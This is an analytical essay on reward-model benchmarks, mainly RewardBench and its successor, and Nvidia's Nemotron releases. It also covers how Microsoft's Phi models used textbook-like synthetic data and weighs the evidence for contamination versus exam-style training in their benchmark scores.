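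Nvidia's 340B reward model scored 92.0% in June 2024, ahead of 90.8% for its closest rival, ArmoRM. Its lead came from hard chat, where it scored 87.1% to ArmoRM's 76.8%. Nvidia's overall figure leaves out a group of older test sets that the original formula counted at half weight. With those included, the scores are 89.3% and 89.0%. Nvidia had a reasonable case for leaving them out, because they favour models trained on the matching training data. Nvidia's 70B model scored 94.1% that October, only 0.3 points ahead of a model from the Chinese company Skywork.

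By then Lambert had called for RewardBench to be replaced. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, from June 2024, he wrote that most of the leading models had scored between 60% and 70% when the benchmark came out three months earlier, and that the best now scored above 90%. He acknowledged bugs in the data and doubts about whether the scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning.

Wang (2025), who led the HelpSteer papers, described some of the bugs in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Right and wrong answers to mathematics problems were formatted differently, so a reward model could tell them apart without doing any maths. In parts of the hard chat category, GPT-4 had chosen the "better" answer. This probably hurt Nvidia, because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, which Nvidia had avoided using for legal reasons. Nvidia's 70B model was within about two points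 of Skywork's where people had chosen the better answer, but 11 to 19 points behind where GPT-4 had.

Wang estimated that only about 95% of RewardBench's labels were correct, and the best models had reached that score by December 2024. The HelpSteer3 paper called the test "no longer relevant" for top models, though *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used it alongside its successor.

Lambert and several colleagues designed that successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses mostly unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on those. *RewardBench 2* also adds a category for questions with several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score both "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer, without a large gap between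 the two. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's 70B model fell from 93.9% to 76.7%. Much of that fall may come from the format. A model that wins 93.9% of single comparisons would win three in a row only 83% of the time if its mistakes were independent. But mistakes tend to cluster on difficult prompts, so the format probably explains less of the fall than this calculation suggests. Skywork's new 8B model, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 84.1% at about a ninth of the size of Nvidia's.

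### What a high score predicts

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark is a good predictor of how well a reward model works for best-of-N sampling.

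They also used 17 reward models to train one of Ai2's Tülu 3 models with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Four of the results show how little the benchmark score can matter:

| Reward model built on | Comparisons used to train it | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
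| Tülu | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score hardly improved the Tülu model, although it was the best at picking answers. It was built on a different post-trained model. A much weaker reward model, built on Tülu itself, improved Tülu almost as much as the most effective one did. Very poor reward models still made Tülu worse, and one that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the result to 38.0.

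Nvidia's own success fits this pattern. Nvidia used the 70B reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model it had built the reward model from. The score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, above GPT-4o's 79.3. But the gain also depended heavily on the training algorithm. Nvidia reached 85.0 with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, but only 58.6 with PPO and the same reward model. GPT-4 Turbo graded the test, and it may not be able to judge answers from models better than itself.

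Scores on the original RewardBench are a worse guide. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's score from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably improve its scores on newer tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF (2024)* reported that, among top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse results when the models were used in training. Developers had probably tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik's team found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely on outside developers' models than on the team's own, which had not been tuned for either version.

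They advised copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of using its weights. By that standard, the HelpSteer2 dataset may have been more useful than either of the reward models Nvidia released. Its licence requires only that users give credit, so any company can use it to train a reward model that matches the company's own language model.

### Why Nvidia releases models and data

Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron, gave two reasons for building open models in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* (February 2026). First, Nvidia has to decide which calculations its future chips should speed up, such as those for mixture-of-experts models or low-precision numbers. Customers like Meta know a lot about this but keep their most expensive findings secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. Second, Nvidia can sell more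 chips when more people build things with AI. Catanzaro insisted that this was a business decision and not charity.

Only the second reason explains why Nvidia publishes anything, since it could learn about chip design from private models. Catanzaro's best evidence came from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. In 2006 the company's chief scientist came to promote it at Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a student. Catanzaro spent about fifteen minutes moving part of a program to CUDA, and it ran 200 times faster. He changed his research plans and later joined the company.

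Lambert suggested that open models also help keep research on Nvidia's chips instead of AMD's. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia wasn't trying to prevent competition, but agreed that it had a selfish interest in staying close to researchers. In November Lambert added a more defensive motive for Nvidia. If a few large customers dominate AI, he argued, they can design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits, so it benefits from having many smaller customers.

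This business model also makes it easier to share data. In 2025 Nvidia began publishing pretraining datasets, which few companies do because of the legal risk. Catanzaro said the company had been "a little gun-shy" about such investments until its view of openness changed that year. Lambert, whose team at Ai2 regularly used Nemotron's post-training data, was grateful.

By January 2026, about 500 people were working nearly full-time on Nemotron. Earlier, separate groups at Nvidia had built overlapping models and datasets, which Catanzaro thought had slowed the project. The leaders persuaded these groups to join a single effort with about twenty areas, each under one person who makes the final decisions.

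Nvidia released Nano, the first Nemotron 3 model, in December 2025. The numbering is confusing because Nvidia had already used "Nemotron-3" for a model in 2023, and Nemotron-4 340B is older than Nemotron 3 Nano. Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active, and came with its training recipes, code and datasets. Nvidia planned to release the larger Super and Ultra models in the first half of 2026. In the interview, Lambert said Nano was on course to become one of the ten most downloaded models of its size.

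### Huang's resignation and return

By November Lambert was more worried. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, Lambert called the resignation a major setback for American open models in a post on the 14th. He regarded open models as one of Huang's personal bets and expected much of their funding to disappear. He also valued Huang's political influence, because he feared that a cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model would lead to badly written restrictions on all open models.

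Huang returned on 23 November, and the podcast of 2 December called the affair "Jensen's blip". His return removed the immediate threat to the funding, so nobody found out whether it would have survived without him. Catanzaro's account suggests that some of it would have, because Nvidia would still have needed to train models to design chips. The published datasets and the help for outside developers were probably more vulnerable, because they benefit Nvidia less directly.

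Lambert thought Nemotron had not yet accomplished its mission, even after a period of generous funding. He agreed with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the scarce resource was talent, and that the leading closed labs already employed most of it. At that point he considered Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, the best Western open-weight model in some time.

Nvidia announced its next attempt, Nemotron 4 Super, on 1 December. Lambert was optimistic about American open models but felt sorry for Nvidia's researchers because the company had publicly promised their model before it was ready.

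## Microsoft's Phi: textbook-like training data and benchmark scores

Nvidia used synthetic data mainly in post-training, while Microsoft's Phi team used it from the start, aiming for text as clear as a good textbook. The Phi models did as well on benchmark exams as much larger models, and critics accused Microsoft of training them on the test questions. The evidence mostly supports a milder explanation, that much of the training material resembled exams, which taught the models real skills but made them look better than they were at other work.

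### The recipe, from phi-1 to Phi-4

The Phi team began with code. Most code on the internet is poor teaching material, because much of it only sets options or makes no sense without other files. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a student learning to program. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and used it to select 6 billion tokens of code. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The researchers varied the topic and the intended reader so that GPT-3.5 would not keep producing much the same lesson.

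After pretraining on this mixture, phi-1 solved 29% of HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions from descriptions. The score rose to 51% after the team fine-tuned the model on 180 million tokens of GPT-3.5-generated exercises, which had the same format as the test.

Phi-1's training data included 6 billion tokens of code that people had written. Interconnects' *Phi 3 and Arctic*, Lambert's post from spring 2024, mistakenly describes the model as trained exclusively on synthetic textbooks, "but only 6 billion tokens of it". His description fits the next model, phi-1.5, better. For that model, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on science, daily life and common sense, and the code from phi-1 was the only part of the training data that people had written.

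Microsoft brought web pages back into the training data as the Phi models grew. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft trained Phi-3 first on web text filtered for educational value, then on a stricter selection of web text combined with synthetic text. It deliberately filtered out some facts. The report's example is the result of a Premier League match on a particular day, which might be useful to a very large model but takes up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning.

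In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) raised the synthetic share again, to 40% of the training tokens, with rewritten web pages making up another 15%. They made 50 kinds of synthetic data. For one of them, a model turned a passage from a scientific article into an exercise, criticised the exercise as too easy, and rewrote it. The synthetic text came to only 290 billion tokens, so training made nearly 14 passes over it.

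| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Tokens processed in training | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 | 51 billion | about a seventh |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 | 150 billion | over 80% |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 | 1.4 trillion | a mix with web text |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 | 3.3 trillion | under half |
| Phi-3-medium | May 2024 | 14 | 4.8 trillion | under half |
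| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 | about 10 trillion | 55%, plus some of the code |

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a smaller model whose 5 trillion training tokens include Phi-4's synthetic data. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers a version of Phi-4 trained to write out long solutions, using examples from OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Three explanations of a high score

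Suppose a test includes this question: "A baker fills six trays with eight rolls each and sells 31 rolls. How many are left?" A model could get the correct answer, 17, in several ways.

One is contamination, where the question or a close copy of it was in the training data. The model has memorised the answer and might still output 17 if the question were changed so that the baker sold 30 rolls.

Another is exam practice. The training data may contain thousands of similar problems, each with a short story, two steps and a whole-number answer. A model trained on these can solve new ones with different numbers, but it may fail to do the same calculation from a page of delivery notes and till receipts.

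The model may also have a more general ability, distilled from a stronger model. If it learned to keep track of quantities from the stronger model's explanations, it should be able to handle the receipts too.

New questions in the same style will expose contamination, but a model with plenty of exam practice will pass them. To tell exam practice from general ability, the tester has to change the kind of task. A real score usually combines contamination, exam practice and general ability.

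### Lambert's argument about Phi-3

Phi-3-mini scored 68.8% on MMLU, ahead of Llama 3 8B's 66.5%, although Llama had twice as many parameters and had trained on more than four times as much text. Lambert's rough model predicted MMLU scores from active parameters and the amount of training data, and Phi scored well above its predictions. People on Twitter and Discord accused the Phi team of training on the test, as they had after Phi-2.

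Lambert thought accusations of cheating missed the point. He argued that Phi models effectively learn from textbooks, which contain many facts relevant to MMLU's multiple-choice questions and have similar formatting. Textbook-like data can therefore raise the score without cheating, and he thought it more useful to show that the right data "can totally break MMLU" than to accuse anyone. He added that Phi-3's Chatbot Arena score was "highly unlikely" to reflect its MMLU gain, presumably because visitors to the site seldom ask exam questions.

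He overstated how much of Phi-3's data was textbooks, since more than half was filtered web text. But there is good evidence that textbook-like data raises MMLU scores. Li and colleagues trained one version of phi-1.5 on filtered web text alone, and it scored 30.9% on MMLU. The mostly synthetic version scored 37.6%, more than doubling the margin over random guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, the two versions scored about the same, at 47.8% and 47.6%. The synthetic text also helped outside school subjects, on some tests of common sense.

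Lambert's prediction was right. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in mid-2024, Phi-3-medium was about 30 points below Llama 3 8B, so it would have won about 46% of their matchups, even though it led by 11.5 percentage points on MMLU. Microsoft's own figures for its next models show a similar pattern on Arena Hard, which tests difficult chat requests. Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 78.9% on MMLU and 37.9 on Arena Hard. Google's Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini scored lower on MMLU (71.3% and 77.2%) but higher on Arena Hard (42 and 75).

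### New questions in the same style

The Phi team looked for contamination from the beginning. Gunasekar and colleagues found four HumanEval questions that shared 13 consecutive words with one of phi-1's exercises, and all four turned out to be harmless coincidences. They then searched for exercises whose code had a similar meaning and structure to a HumanEval solution, removed them and retrained the model. For comparison they used StarCoder, an open code model twelve times the size of phi-1. The results with the strictest definition of a match were:

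| HumanEval questions | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Removing the matches left the overall score unchanged, which is strong evidence against contamination. However, phi-1's original lead over StarCoder came entirely from questions that resembled its exercises. The team also removed 40% of the exercises, including some only vaguely similar to the test. Phi-1 then scored 45.1%, six questions ahead of StarCoder, a lead the paper describes as "a large margin".

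Another of the team's tests gives clearer evidence that phi-1 benefited from practising on benchmark-like problems. Colleagues who hadn't seen the exercises wrote 50 deliberately odd programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, whereas phi-1 had led by 51% to 34% on HumanEval in the same comparison. Matching StarCoder was still impressive for such a small model, but most of phi-1's lead had depended on familiar kinds of problem.

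The data company Scale AI ran an outside check. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a private counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems like the one about the baker. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other workers solved each new problem independently, and the team discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. The 1,205 problems that passed all the checks became GSM1k.

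The two sets were closely matched. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. If a model does much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the most likely reason is that its developer's training or selection methods favoured GSM8K.

The team tested each model with two prompts, which used different worked examples and answer formats. The scores below are from the standard prompt, and the team calculated the gaps before rounding.

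| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Phi and Mistral families were systematically overfitted to GSM8K. That seems right for phi-1.5 and phi-2. The evidence against Phi-3 is weaker, because chance can easily produce a two-point gap and most of Phi-3-mini's gap disappeared with the other prompt. Phi also wasn't unusual, since Llama 3 8B, which isn't known for synthetic textbooks, had a similar gap on the standard prompt. Memorised answers can't explain how phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many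 as Llama 2 70B, which has 25 times as many parameters.

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the gaps either. If a model has memorised a test, it should assign a high probability to the exact wording of the questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggested that some developers had instead collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it.

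For Phi-4, Microsoft used a stricter filter that compared sequences of both 13 and 7 words. It caught a puzzle about a boat crew whose average weight rises when a heavier man replaces an oarsman. The unknown was the number of oarsmen in the training version and the new man's weight in the test version. Abdin and colleagues admitted that such filters miss rephrased questions, so they also tested Phi-4 on the American AMC 10 and AMC 12 maths contests of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all their training data. Their three candidate models each averaged more than 89 points out of 150, equivalent to about 15 of the 25 questions, and Phi-4 beat much larger models, including GPT-4o.

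This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for Phi-4's high score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. But AMC questions are similar in style to MATH, and Phi-4's training data included tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions. Training on these would help with a new contest as much as with an old one.

### Different kinds of task

Phi-4's results varied much more when the type of task changed. Abdin and colleagues compared it with several models, including GPT-4o, which had generated much of its training data:

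| Test | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's private test) | 56.2 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on both GPQA and MATH but trailed it by 16 points on PhiBench, a test written by Microsoft's own researchers. PhiBench includes tasks such as debugging a program or finding the error in a proof. The researchers also used it to guide Phi-4's development, which should have favoured Phi-4.

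IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "answer in exactly three bullet points". Abdin and colleagues called the low score a real weakness and blamed it partly on synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning. They were confident that targeted synthetic data would fix it. That is plausible, but it would mean training the model for another benchmark.

Phi-4's SimpleQA score looks worst, but it is weaker evidence of poor factual recall than the TriviaQA results. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to admit when it didn't know something, while SimpleQA's scoring formula slightly rewards lucky guesses. Before this training, the base model had scored higher than Qwen. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0% and Mixtral 82.2%, although they were less than two points apart on MMLU. This gap is roughly what one would expect after removing the football results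 from the training data.

Phi-4 did nearly match GPT-4o on Arena Hard, scoring 75.4 against 75.6. But in the last round of training, Phi-4 learned to favor whichever answer in a pair GPT-4o had judged better. Arena Hard also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so part of this gain may come from training on a similar model's judgments.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Microsoft argued that Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o on science and maths showed that its methods went beyond distillation. The training process gives good reason to believe this. When a collected question had no reliable solution, the team generated several answers and kept the most common one, which is right more often than a single attempt. Phi-4 could therefore learn from better answers than its teacher model normally gave.

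The team also looked for the words that a solution depended on. They took a partly written answer, generated many endings, and measured what share reached the correct result. If adding one word sharply raised or lowered that share, they trained Phi-4 to prefer the better word at that point. The training round based mainly on this method raised Phi-4's GPQA score from 47.3 to 53.6, past GPT-4o's 50.6.

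Both methods need questions with a definite answer, to count votes or check results. They can produce real improvements that don't come from a teacher model, but mostly on the kind of problem that is also convenient for benchmarks.

### Studies of synthetic pretraining data

Finished models differ in many ways, so the effect of synthetic text is hard to isolate by comparing them. Abdin and colleagues therefore trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It beat Phi-3-medium by 12.1 points on HumanEval and 0.8 on MMLU but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. For this reason, they kept ordinary web text in the final mixture.

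Independent research also supports training on mixtures. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different combinations of web text, rephrased web text and generated textbooks. Models trained only on generated textbooks were notably worse at predicting many other kinds of text, especially when the training budget was small. With larger budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The study measured how well models predict text, so it doesn't contradict Phi's exam results, but it suggests that training only on textbooks has a drawback that exams don't measure.

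Researchers are still refining the textbook idea. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks work better in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, if developers organise them as whole books. The effect appeared in two model settings, but the researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Benchmark tuning beyond Phi

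In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggested that they were essentially new Phi models. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi work, had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, and gpt-oss, like Phi, was better at exams than at general knowledge. Goedecke guessed that synthetic data appealed to OpenAI because it makes a public model safer. This is conjecture, since OpenAI hasn't published the training data, but the motive is believable because when Li and colleagues tried 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive text, phi-1.5 failed on 34 and Llama 2 7B on 54.

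Phi's history supports the newsletter's view that benchmark tuning alone doesn't explain the success of the leading Chinese open-weight models, because training towards a test can teach a useful skill while inflating the score. It also shows why a private test can't establish whether a high public score reflects real skill. A model trained on enough exam-style questions will do well on both tests if they share that style. If the private tasks are different, as Amazon's software tasks may be, a low score could mean that the model had memorised the public test or only that it had been trained on other kinds of task.
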